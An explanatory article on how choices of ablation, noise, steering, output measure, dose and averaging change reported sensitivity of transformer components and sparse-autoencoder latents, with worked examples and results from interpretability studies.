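# Statistical pitfalls in reporting how sensitive neural network internals are to perturbation

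## What perturbation experiments measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. To find out how a network arrives at its probabilities, researchers interfere with it while it runs. They delete, add noise to or shift some of the numbers inside it and measure how much the output changes. This is a standard method of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. The findings are often comparisons, for example that one part of the network is three times as sensitive as another. Such a comparison depends both on the network and on how the experimenter chose to perturb it, score the change in output and average the results.

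### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 768 of them in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that still serves as the field's laboratory animal. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds something to the vector at every token. The running total is the residual stream. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, write the two steps as

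$$\tilde r_\ell = r_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}_1(r_\ell)), \qquad r_{\ell+1} = \tilde r_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}_2(\tilde r_\ell)),$$

where $r_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ and LN rescales a vector before a component reads it. The plus signs are what make these experiments possible. Since each component only adds its output to the stream, an experimenter can replace one contribution, leave the rest in place and let the later layers react.

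An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and token. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) calls a single entry of this vector a neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible token and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for better units with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network trained on the activations of the model under study. The SAE expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers can then delete or amplify each dictionary entry, or latent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, caution that this training finds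 one sparse description that reconstructs the data well, but does not show that the description is unique. Whether a latent has any effect in the model is a separate question, which researchers usually investigate by perturbing it.

### Ablation, noise and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts. Resample ablation uses its output on another input, which the experimenter either draws at random or builds to differ from the original in one respect.

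*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not an inherently neutral value for a component. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on every input, later layers have trained with that value, and a zero is unusual for them. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component had computed about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or as unlike anything they met in training. Their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least damage, to keep spoofing small.

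Noise injection keeps the component in place but randomly changes its output. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) apply the two common kinds of noise to the outputs of attention and MLP components. Gaussian noise adds to every entry an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Dropout sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the result by $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$, an entry of 4 becomes 0 half the time and 8 the other half. Both methods preserve each entry's average value, but they distribute the noise differently. Dropout adds variance $x^2p/(1-p)$ to an entry $x$, so it changes large entries the most, while Gaussian noise adds the same variance, $σ^2$, to every entry.

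Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, write it as

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d,$$

with $d$ a direction of length one and α the length of the push. The direction may come from an SAE latent, from the difference between two activations or from a random number generator. Some studies state α in units of the network's own scale: *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) multiplies it by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

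### Four output measures

After a perturbation changes a network's output, the experimenter has to measure the size of the change. Suppose the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three tokens can come next. Perturbing component A gives one new set of probabilities for these tokens, and perturbing component B gives another.

| | Paris | Rome | London | KL divergence | Fall in logit difference | Rise in loss | Answer changed |
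|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | | | |
| A perturbed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.097 | 1.03 | 0.34 | no |
| B perturbed | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.039 | 0.15 | 0.15 | no |
| A divided by B | | | | 2.5 | 6.7 | 2.2 | undefined |

KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the perturbation, $P$, with the one after it, $Q$, using the formula $\sum P \ln(P/Q)$. For A that is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or 0.097 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the result slightly, to 0.109 nats.

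Logit difference compares the logits of two tokens, the correct one and a chosen wrong one. Here it is the logit of Paris minus the logit of Rome, which equals ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 before perturbing A and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 after. Loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, so perturbing A raises it by ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. The rate of changed answers is the percentage of prompts on which the most probable token changes. On this prompt, Paris remains the most probable token both times.

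So A is 2.2, 2.5 or 6.7 times as sensitive as B, depending on the measure, even on one prompt with no noise or arithmetic errors. The logit difference emphasizes A because A happens to move probability towards Rome, whereas B moves it towards London, which that measure doesn't include.

Each measure has defenders and known defects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust logit difference most because components add to the logits, so the measure reflects partial effects roughly linearly. They also warn that it can falsely indicate success when a patch only damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit. KL divergence detects any deviation, including irrelevant ones, and is never negative. The change in loss can be negative because a perturbation may help on some tokens, and in an average those gains cancel harm on others. Counting changed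 answers suits a final check on whether the model still answers correctly, but it misses any effect too small to change an answer.

### Six choices behind one ratio

*Depth Registers Unlock W4A4 on SwiGLU* (Liu, 2026) makes a real claim of the "three times as sensitive" kind. Liu added Gaussian noise at two places in a 300-million-parameter language model, the input of the attention block's last linear map and the input of the MLP's. At a relative noise level of 0.1, the loss rose by 0.0018 nats for attention and 0.0049 nats for the MLP, which Liu reports as a 2.7-fold asymmetry. Producing that number requires six choices.

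| Choice | In Liu's experiment | Also defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Noise scaled to each entry, at every layer at once | Noise of equal absolute length; ablation; one layer at a time |
| Population of inputs | Held-out web text | Prompts from one task |
| Output measure | Change in loss | KL divergence, logit difference, changed answers |
| Summary | Mean over the text, then over three networks | Median; mean square |
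| Comparison | Ratio of damage at equal noise | Ratio of noise at equal damage |
| Source of uncertainty | No interval for the ratio | Variation over texts, noise draws or retrained networks |

The choice of perturbation alone can change how important a component appears by a factor of about nine. Li and Janson tested the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

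That inflation varies between components, so it distorts the ratios between them. Guo and colleagues used factual recall questions to compare zeroing a component with swapping in its output from another prompt. The first MLP of GPT-2 small ranks 9th of 24 components by zero ablation and 1st by their swap-based score. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used ablation to rank heads as candidate backups (a backup head takes over when another head fails) and scored how well the ranking separated true backups from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plain one-at-a-time ablation scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means.

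Sometimes the choice of replacement value hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most relevant to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than the spread across random subsamples of the data. Removing several heads that are important to a task may reduce performance so much that the replacement value makes little difference, but nobody can know in advance whether this will be true of a new component.

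The population of inputs matters because components specialise. Suppose perturbing component A raises the loss by 1 nat on one token in a hundred and has no effect elsewhere, while perturbing B raises it by 0.02 nats on every token. Over ordinary text, B is twice as sensitive as A. Over prompts chosen so that every measured token is one A affects, A is fifty times as sensitive as B. A reader told only that "A matters more than B" cannot tell whether the result holds for ordinary text or only for prompts like these.

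The choice of output measure can substantially change a published result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted the subject of factual prompts, restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time, and measured how much this recovered the correct answer. They divided the total recovery at the subject's last token by the recovery at its middle tokens. When they corrupted prompts by swapping in another subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With Gaussian noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77. Depending on the corruption and output measure, the last token therefore appears to matter anywhere from somewhat less than the middle tokens to more than four times as much.

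How researchers summarize their measurements gets less attention than it deserves. Lee and Heimersheim averaged KL divergence over about 2 million tokens and concede that the mean may oversimplify. Guo and colleagues average the squared change, which gives large effects extra weight. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits, the sub-networks that carry out a task, by scoring connections on many inputs and combining the scores. When they replaced the sum with the median on one task in a Llama model and kept the rest of the method fixed, the overlap with a reference circuit dropped from 0.571 to 0.086, where 1 means identical.

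When Liu doubles the noise, the loss rises by 0.0073 nats at the attention site and 0.020 nats at the MLP site, roughly four times the earlier values at both sites. Liu describes the attention curve as close to linear, but its values at these two noise levels look quadratic. If damage grows with the square of the noise, the attention site needs only about 1.6 times as much noise (the square root of 2.7) to be damaged as much as the MLP site. The same pair of curves can therefore be reported as "2.7 times as sensitive" or "tolerates 1.6 times as much noise". Other studies compare a component with random perturbations instead of with another component, and their results depend on the choice of null baseline.

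The last choice is how to estimate uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues report standard errors of at most 1.58 percentage points, from the formula $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ with accuracy $a$ and at least 1,000 samples. These are correct for new prompts given to the same trained model, but they don't account for variation between training runs. Liu trained each of three model variants once. Their noise curves nearly coincide, which is somewhat reassuring, but three networks from nearly the same recipe are weak evidence for Liu's conclusion that the asymmetry is a property of the architecture. Unless a study states all six choices, "A is three times as sensitive as B" has no definite meaning, and two laboratories can report conflicting results that are both correct.

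### The effect as a random variable

A component's effect depends on the prompt and is not a fixed property of the component. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measures such effects using an idea from medical statistics. In its example, after the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%. The total effect is the resulting change in the he-to-she ratio. A neuron's indirect effect is the part that passes through that neuron, measured as the change in the ratio when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron is set to the value it would have had with "man". Both effects vary with the profession in the prompt.

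Méloux and colleagues write the indirect effect of component $e$ on a single input as a score. For a network without internal randomness it is

$$S(e, x, x_{\mathrm{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\mathrm{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $x$ is the input, $x_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is the altered input, $M_e(\cdot)$ is the component's output on either one and $Y$ is the output measure. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so signs need checking before anyone compares papers.) Inputs vary, so $S$ is a random variable. The usual target is its mean over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of input pairs:

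$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x_{\mathrm{corr}})\sim\mathcal D}\,[\,S(e, x, x_{\mathrm{corr}})\,].$$

In Joshi and colleagues' terms, $\mu_e$ is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. The average over a study's 145 or 500 prompts is an estimator, a procedure for approximating it. The mean has become the default. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) routinely reports average indirect effects, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) emphasises average behaviour over a distribution of interest more than behaviour on a single query.

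Writing down the estimand makes most of the hidden choices explicit. The perturbation is specified by $x_{\mathrm{corr}}$, the population by $\mathcal D$, the output measure by $Y$ and the summary by the expectation. For zero ablation or steering, zeros or the shifted activation replace $M_e(x_{\mathrm{corr}})$. Because the summary is a mean, it gives little information about any one prompt. A mean effect of 0.1 could come from a component with an effect of 0.1 on every input, or from one with an effect of 1.0 on a tenth of the inputs and none on the rest. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that exact scores for a single connection typically vary across inputs by about half their mean.

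## Size and place of the intervention

Part of the variation in effects between inputs comes from the intervention itself. Zeroing an activation of length 20 moves the network's internal state ten times as far as zeroing one of length 2, so we should expect the output to change more. Yet researchers usually report both as "the effect of ablation". The usual way of choosing which token to ablate at can also distort comparisons.

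### Dose

The dose of an intervention is the distance it moves an activation, which is $\lVert x' - x\rVert$ if $x$ becomes $x'$. In steering, the experimenter sets the dose by choosing the length of the vector added to the activation. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to all 768 entries of a GPT-2 small activation gives a dose of about $0.1\sqrt{768}$, or 2.8. In zero ablation, the dose is the length of the component's output on the given input, so the experimenter does not set it. In mean ablation, it is the distance between that output and the component's average output.

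Suppose that ablating latent A moves the residual stream by 4 units and changes the output by 0.04 nats of KL divergence, while ablating latent B moves it by 12 units and changes the output by 0.06 nats. B has 1.5 times the effect of A, but A has twice the effect per unit of movement (0.010 nats against 0.005). Both comparisons are valid. The raw effect measures how much the output depends on what the latent contributes at its usual strength, while the effect per unit measures how strongly the network responds to a perturbation of fixed size in that direction. It is a mistake to draw conclusions about one from a measurement of the other.

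### Matching by length, angle or output change

The simplest way to make steering interventions equal in size is to give every steering vector the same length. *How Far Can You Steer* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four chat models. But adding a vector of length 10 is a large change where the residual stream typically has length 20 and a small one where it has length 200, and the typical length varies with depth and between models. Raj therefore also reports the size of the change as a fraction of the residual stream's average length at that layer, which would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

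Two pushes of equal relative length can still be unequal, because one may mostly stretch the activation while the other turns it aside. Each component rescales the residual stream before reading it, which partly undoes stretching but not turning. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate an activation $a$ by an angle θ and keep its length constant:

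$$a(\theta) = \cos(\theta)\,a + \sin(\theta)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\hat d_\perp,$$

where $\hat d_\perp$ is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to $a$, scaled to length one. An activation of length 100 turned by 40° is still 100 units long and lands 68 units from where it started. The price is that rotation also takes something away. At 40° only 77% of the original activation is left, so the experimenter has weakened everything it encoded as well as adding something new. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their main test with plain addition and reached the same conclusion, so in their case the distinction didn't matter much.

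Other researchers match interventions by their effect on the output instead of by how far they move the activations. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) runs each steering method at a range of strengths on a fixed set of calibration texts and picks the strength at which the method's average KL divergence reaches a common target. Raj uses a version of this for control directions, matching them to the steering vector by off-target KL divergence, which is the change in output where the steering isn't supposed to have an effect. This is a good way to test whether a steering vector changes the intended behaviour more than an equally disruptive perturbation would. It can't show which direction the network is more sensitive to, because the matching has already made the output changes equal.

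### When the response is flat and then rises

Dividing an effect by its dose gives a fair comparison only if the effect is proportional to the dose, and often it isn't. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2 small's activations on real text in random directions. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's and similarly found that the output hardly changed within a region but changed sharply at its edge. Randomly initialised networks have no such regions, and the edges get sharper with training and model size.

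Suppose the output doesn't change for doses up to 5, and beyond that the KL divergence rises by 0.1 nats per unit. The normalised effect is then 0 nats per unit at a dose of 4, 0.05 at a dose of 10 and 0.075 at a dose of 20, so the same direction has three different "sensitivities". Two latents with exactly this response would look different merely because one usually has a larger activation.

A single correction for the plateau also won't work everywhere. In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved between GPT-2 Large's activations for prompts that differed only in the last token. For some pairs of prompts, the output did not change at first and then jumped, while for others it changed at a fairly steady rate. Plateaus were flatter when more layers lay between the intervention and the measurement, and they disappeared when the researchers held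 the MLP outputs constant. An early layer may therefore look more tolerant of small perturbations than a late one partly because more layers follow it.

Dividing KL divergence by length causes problems even without a plateau. Because KL divergence can't go below zero, it grows roughly with the square of the dose for small, smooth changes, so doubling the dose still about doubles the KL divergence per unit of length. Dividing by the square of the length would fix this for small doses but could fail badly for larger ones.

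An alternative is to measure the dose needed to produce a given change in output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim record the smallest angle at which the response passes a threshold. They first tried a single threshold for all directions but had to abandon it. Measured by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as responsive as the least, so some directions never reached the threshold and others passed it at very small angles. They now set a threshold for each pair of directions. This suits their purpose, which is to compare a pair with mixtures of the two, but angles from different pairs are no longer comparable. Plotting the whole curve of effect against dose avoids the problem but requires many more runs.

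### A comparison that changes sign

Normalising by length can reverse a real result. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) ablated single latents by subtracting each one's contribution (its activation times its direction) from the residual stream, and measured the KL divergence. The dose is the length of that contribution, and it rises with how often a latent fires (has a nonzero activation). The median dose was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth.

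Noël then compared 40 rarely firing latents from a trained dictionary with 35 latents of matching frequency from an untrained dictionary with random directions. The summary statistic was the Hodges–Lehmann ratio, which is the median of the 1,400 ratios obtained by dividing the effect of each latent in one group by the effect of each latent in the other. A few extreme latents can't shift this median far.

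With raw KL divergence, the ratio was 0.683 (95% interval 0.459 to 0.961), so the trained latents mattered less than the random ones. With KL divergence per unit of length, the ratio was 1.687 (interval 1.171 to 2.498), so the trained latents mattered more. Both calculations used the same latents and controls. Because both intervals exclude 1, a researcher who computed only one ratio would have a statistically significant result and no reason to suspect that the other ratio would give the opposite result.

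Noël recommends the normalised version. That seems right as a warning about raw effects, but the normalised ratio isn't necessarily the true one. The raw comparison correctly shows that these rare latents, at their natural strength, change the output less than the controls do. It doesn't show whether the network is insensitive to their directions, and the normalised ratio is only partial evidence on that question. The two ratios together suggest that the controls had doses roughly 2.5 times as large (1.687 divided by 0.683). If KL divergence grows with the square of the dose, the fair ratio would be closer to 4. If many of the smaller doses fell on a plateau, no simple division would give a fair ratio. To settle this, we would need a curve of effect against dose for the same latents.

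### Which token to ablate at

Noël's main result is that the token where a latent's activation is highest depends on the autoencoder. Researchers usually measure the latent's effect at that token, although it fires at many, often a hundred or more in a modest evaluation text. Training another autoencoder with slightly different settings can move the peak, and a comparison of the two dictionaries then becomes a comparison of two places in the text.

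To separate these, Noël trained six autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and another six on the same layer of the smaller Gemma-3-1B. Within each set, all six started from the same random numbers, so that a given latent began as the same direction in each and it makes sense to compare them latent by latent. (Autoencoders that start from different random numbers share only about 30% of their features, according to earlier work that Noël cites.) One of the six was the reference version, and the other five each departed from it in one respect:

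- Two kept the latents' directions close to their random starting points, one more tightly than the other.
- One learned ten times more slowly.
- One let 41 latents fire at each token instead of 82.
- One saw the training text in a different order.

Each dictionary was trained on 12 million tokens. On 384 passages of evaluation text, only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B peaked at the same token in two dictionaries. Choosing at random among the tokens where the latent fires would give 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B, so the dictionaries agree about four times as often as chance but still disagree on most latents. When Noël went from 96 passages to 1,536, agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because more text adds more tokens where the peaks can differ.

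How much this matters for the measured effects depends on where their variance comes from. Some of it arises because some latents have larger effects than others in every dictionary, and some because some dictionaries give larger effects for every latent. The rest is the latent-by-dictionary interaction, which arises when a latent has a larger or smaller effect in one dictionary than those two tendencies predict. If latent 1 has effects of 0.10 and 0.02 in dictionaries A and B, and latent 2 has effects of 0.02 and 0.10, all of the variance is interaction. A reader would conclude from these numbers that what the latents do differs between the two dictionaries.

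Noël measured the interaction with each dictionary at its own top tokens, and again with all six dictionaries at shared tokens.

| Model | Own top tokens | Shared tokens | Shared tokens, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

The first two columns of percentages cover the same latents, 93 in the larger model and 53 in the smaller, so they differ only in where the measurement was made. The 0.0% means "too small to tell from zero", because the estimator can come out negative and Noël then reports zero. The interaction was a modest part of the variance to begin with, but nearly all of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from measuring at different tokens.

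The last column shows results under an alternative rule for choosing shared tokens, which addresses an objection that Noël raises. The original rule ranks each candidate by the lowest activation that any of the six dictionaries gives it. That favours tokens where all six fire strongly over tokens where they differ, and this selection alone could shrink the interaction. The alternative rule pools every dictionary's own top tokens, keeps those where all six fire at all, and ranks them by average activation. Noël wrote down the prediction before running the test. In Gemma-2-2B nothing changed. In Gemma-3-1B the interaction was 6.3%, so part of the apparent improvement was due to the choice of tokens. Only 36 latents met the stricter conditions, and a related measure, of how well a ranking of latents would carry over to other dictionaries, no longer improved by a statistically clear margin. The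 evidence for using shared tokens is therefore solid in Gemma-2-2B but only suggestive in Gemma-3-1B.

For a single latent, the effect varies a great deal from token to token. In a smaller run on 96 passages, with each dictionary tested at its own tokens, 67.4% of all variance lay between measurements of the same latent in the same dictionary. Noël attributes this variance to position, although it also includes anything else the analysis leaves out. Position in the passage, size of activation and rank of activation together account for only 0.5% of it, so the variation doesn't seem to arise simply because some tokens receive a larger intervention.

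The first position in a sequence needs separate treatment because the activation on the opening marker is unusual and autoencoders reconstruct it badly. Including that position lowered the share of variance explained by a released dictionary from 0.863 to −3.5, far worse than always guessing the average.

Professionally trained dictionaries agree somewhat more often than Noël's small, home-made ones, but they still disagree too often to ignore. Noël compared six dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a collection released by Google, by pairing latents with similar directions. The paired latents peaked at the same token 30% to 48% of the time, depending on the two dictionaries compared, and only 60.2% of the time even among near-duplicates. These rates are well above the 13.9% for the home-made dictionaries, which seems to conflict with Noël's suggestion that the home-made set gives a lower bound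 on the instability. However, pairing latents by similarity selects the ones most likely to agree.

Noël also checked five published papers that ablate single latents and report the size of the effect. Four didn't specify the token in the sections that Noël reviewed, and the fifth, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, used one hand-picked token. None reported dividing the effect by the length of the perturbation. A researcher may well have applied a control without reporting it, which the audit wouldn't show. Noël's earlier draft also left out the token, and Noël withdrew a conclusion from it after controlling for the token.

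The study is also limited to two models, both from the Gemma family. Only 55% of the latents in one and 35% in the other fired in every dictionary at a common token, so the controlled results describe the more consistent latents, although position should also matter least for these. The study scored ablations by the size of their effect, so its results may not apply to experiments that swap activations between prompts and count how often the answer changes as expected. Since no released set of dictionaries shares a starting point, nobody can yet run the shared-token test on dictionaries trained at full scale.

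### Replacement values as doses

Length ignores what a movement means to the model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure the dose in other units, namely the difference between a component's values on two matched prompts, such as a true statement and a false one. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and Δ the other prompt's value minus this prompt's. Replacing this prompt's value with $v$ then gives a dose of

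$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

At λ = 1 the value is unchanged. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two prompts' values and no longer distinguishes the prompts. At λ = −1 it equals the other prompt's value.

Suppose a component's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, and λ is scaled to be 1 at the true value and −1 at the false value. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = −2. This overshoots the false statement's value, so later layers receive an exaggerated signal for "false" when the experimenter meant to remove the signal. Replacing the 6 with an overall average of 4 gives λ = 0, as intended. For another pair of statements, with values of 4.5 and 4.3, the same average gives λ = −4. The activation moves by only 0.5, but that is 2.5 times the difference between the two statements' values.

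Ahmad and colleagues found this spread in two attention heads in layer 9 of GPT-2 small that help to supply the right name in indirect object identification. Mean ablation has a median dose of about zero for both heads, but 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, which is the range between the pair's own two values. With resample ablation, the dose λ is roughly equally likely to be near 1 or near −1. It stays near 1, so little changes, when the replacement comes from a prompt of the same kind, and it is near −1 when the replacement comes from the opposite kind. Almost no individual intervention therefore has a dose close to the average of zero.

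Averaging the effect over prompts hides differences in dose. On the true/false task, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution of later components changes roughly linearly as λ goes from 1 to −1 and levels off beyond that. If the relationship were linear throughout, the average effect would equal the effect of the average dose. Because it levels off, the average effect over prompts with widely different doses need not match the effect of any dose the experimenter had in mind. Ahmad and colleagues apply the same idea to self-repair, the observation that later components seem to compensate after an ablation. On their account, many of those components were already counteracting the ablated one, and the ablation reduces this counteraction by an amount that depends on the dose.

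This way of counting needs pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, which aren't available for many tasks. The evidence comes from one true/false task in four models and a small test on GPT-2 small. A slightly curved line also predicts the intermediate doses better than the straight one. A large λ doesn't imply a strange activation, since the average may be an ordinary value for the component and still be far out of range for a pair of prompts whose values are nearly the same.

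Optimal ablation, the search by Li and Janson for the least damaging constant, is an earlier answer to the question of which replacement value to use. The constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[L(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's normal output on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

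The best constant does no more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the input, including a random one. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any extra damage from another such method must therefore be spoofing, since both methods remove all of the component's information about the input. As a check, Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2 small by the damage from swapping in activations from matched prompts with different names. This ranking correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.825 with the one from mean ablation and 0.590 with the one from zero ablation.

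Optimal ablation makes the choice of constant much less arbitrary, but the size of the perturbation still varies. Every prompt gets the same replacement value, so the perturbation is large where the component's normal output is far from that value and small where it is close. Ranking components this way shows how much the model loses without the information they carry, which is usually what people mean by importance. The ranking doesn't show how sensitive the model is to a perturbation of a given size.

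## Heavy-tailed effects and what an average reports

Within one network, some effects can be hundreds of times larger than others, but most studies summarize them with a mean. If a few effects are very large, they mostly determine the mean, and a new sample that misses them can give a very different mean.

### Heavy tails, skew and faulty values

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few extreme values carry much of the total. Mathematicians use a stricter definition: the probability of exceeding $x$ must shrink more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. A simple check is to compute the share of the total that comes from the largest 5% of values. If all values are equal, the share is 5%. For the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times between random events, it is 20%. For the lognormal distribution with spread 2, worked through below, it is 64%.

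Skew and heavy tails are different properties. A distribution is skewed if one side stretches further than the other. The exponential distribution is skewed, but its mean is only 1.44 times its median. A heavy-tailed distribution can be symmetric. If a perturbation greatly improves the loss on a few tokens and greatly worsens it on a few others, the effects may have no skew, but their mean still depends on which of those tokens are in the sample.

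A faulty outlier is an extreme value caused by a measurement error. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes one source. Some activations in Google's Gemma 3 models exceed about 65,500, the largest number that the common 16-bit format can hold, so the computer records infinity. An effect computed from that infinity is meaningless. Rerunning the model at higher precision fixes the problem.

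Genuine extremes recur when the measurement is repeated. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B, a small open model, and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in activation. Nine weights did so on every passage. Deleting values merely because they are large would discard results like this.

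### Where the extreme effects come from

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that some entries of the activation vector are up to 100,000 times larger than others and have values that hardly depend on the input. In Llama-2-7B, these large values occur in two fixed entries of the vector, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break.

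*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how massive activations arise. In one or two early layers, the MLP multiplies two projections of its input together, so a few output entries grow with the square of the input's alignment with one particular direction. Few tokens align with that direction, but those that do make all the affected entries large at once. The middle layers add little to these entries, and the last layers cancel them. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger to a single entry of the MLP's input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress massive activations by changing the architecture without making the model worse at predicting text.

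Removing massive activations severely damages many existing models, though. Owen's team measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia text. Zeroing the massive activations raised it from 5.13 to 8,977 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which models will be badly affected. When the team instead replaced Llama-2-7B's massive activations with their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.13, so how important these activations appear depends heavily on whether the ablation uses zero or the mean.

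A random sample of entries usually misses the few that have large effects. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the six most dominant activations in Pythia-160M, and accuracy fell from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing six random activations lowered it only to 40.6%.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found an even sharper contrast in eight larger models. They studied outlier dimensions, which are entries of the last layer's activation that take extreme values on at least half of all inputs, whereas massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Each model has between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions among several thousand entries. They set some entries to zero and had each model predict the next word of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments.

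| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

When Macocco and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen dimensions, accuracy matched the full model to the third significant digit in every case. They conclude that in most of these models the outlier dimensions push the prediction towards very common words such as "the", which are a sensible default. The last two rows show that an extreme activation does not always have an extreme effect. In OPT-13B, the four dimensions' contributions to the logits roughly cancel.

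Pythia-12B's last layer has 5,120 dimensions, 36 of which are outliers. A random sample of 36 dimensions, taken to estimate how much a typical dimension matters, would miss every outlier about three times in four. The estimate would then be close to zero, with a misleadingly small error bar.

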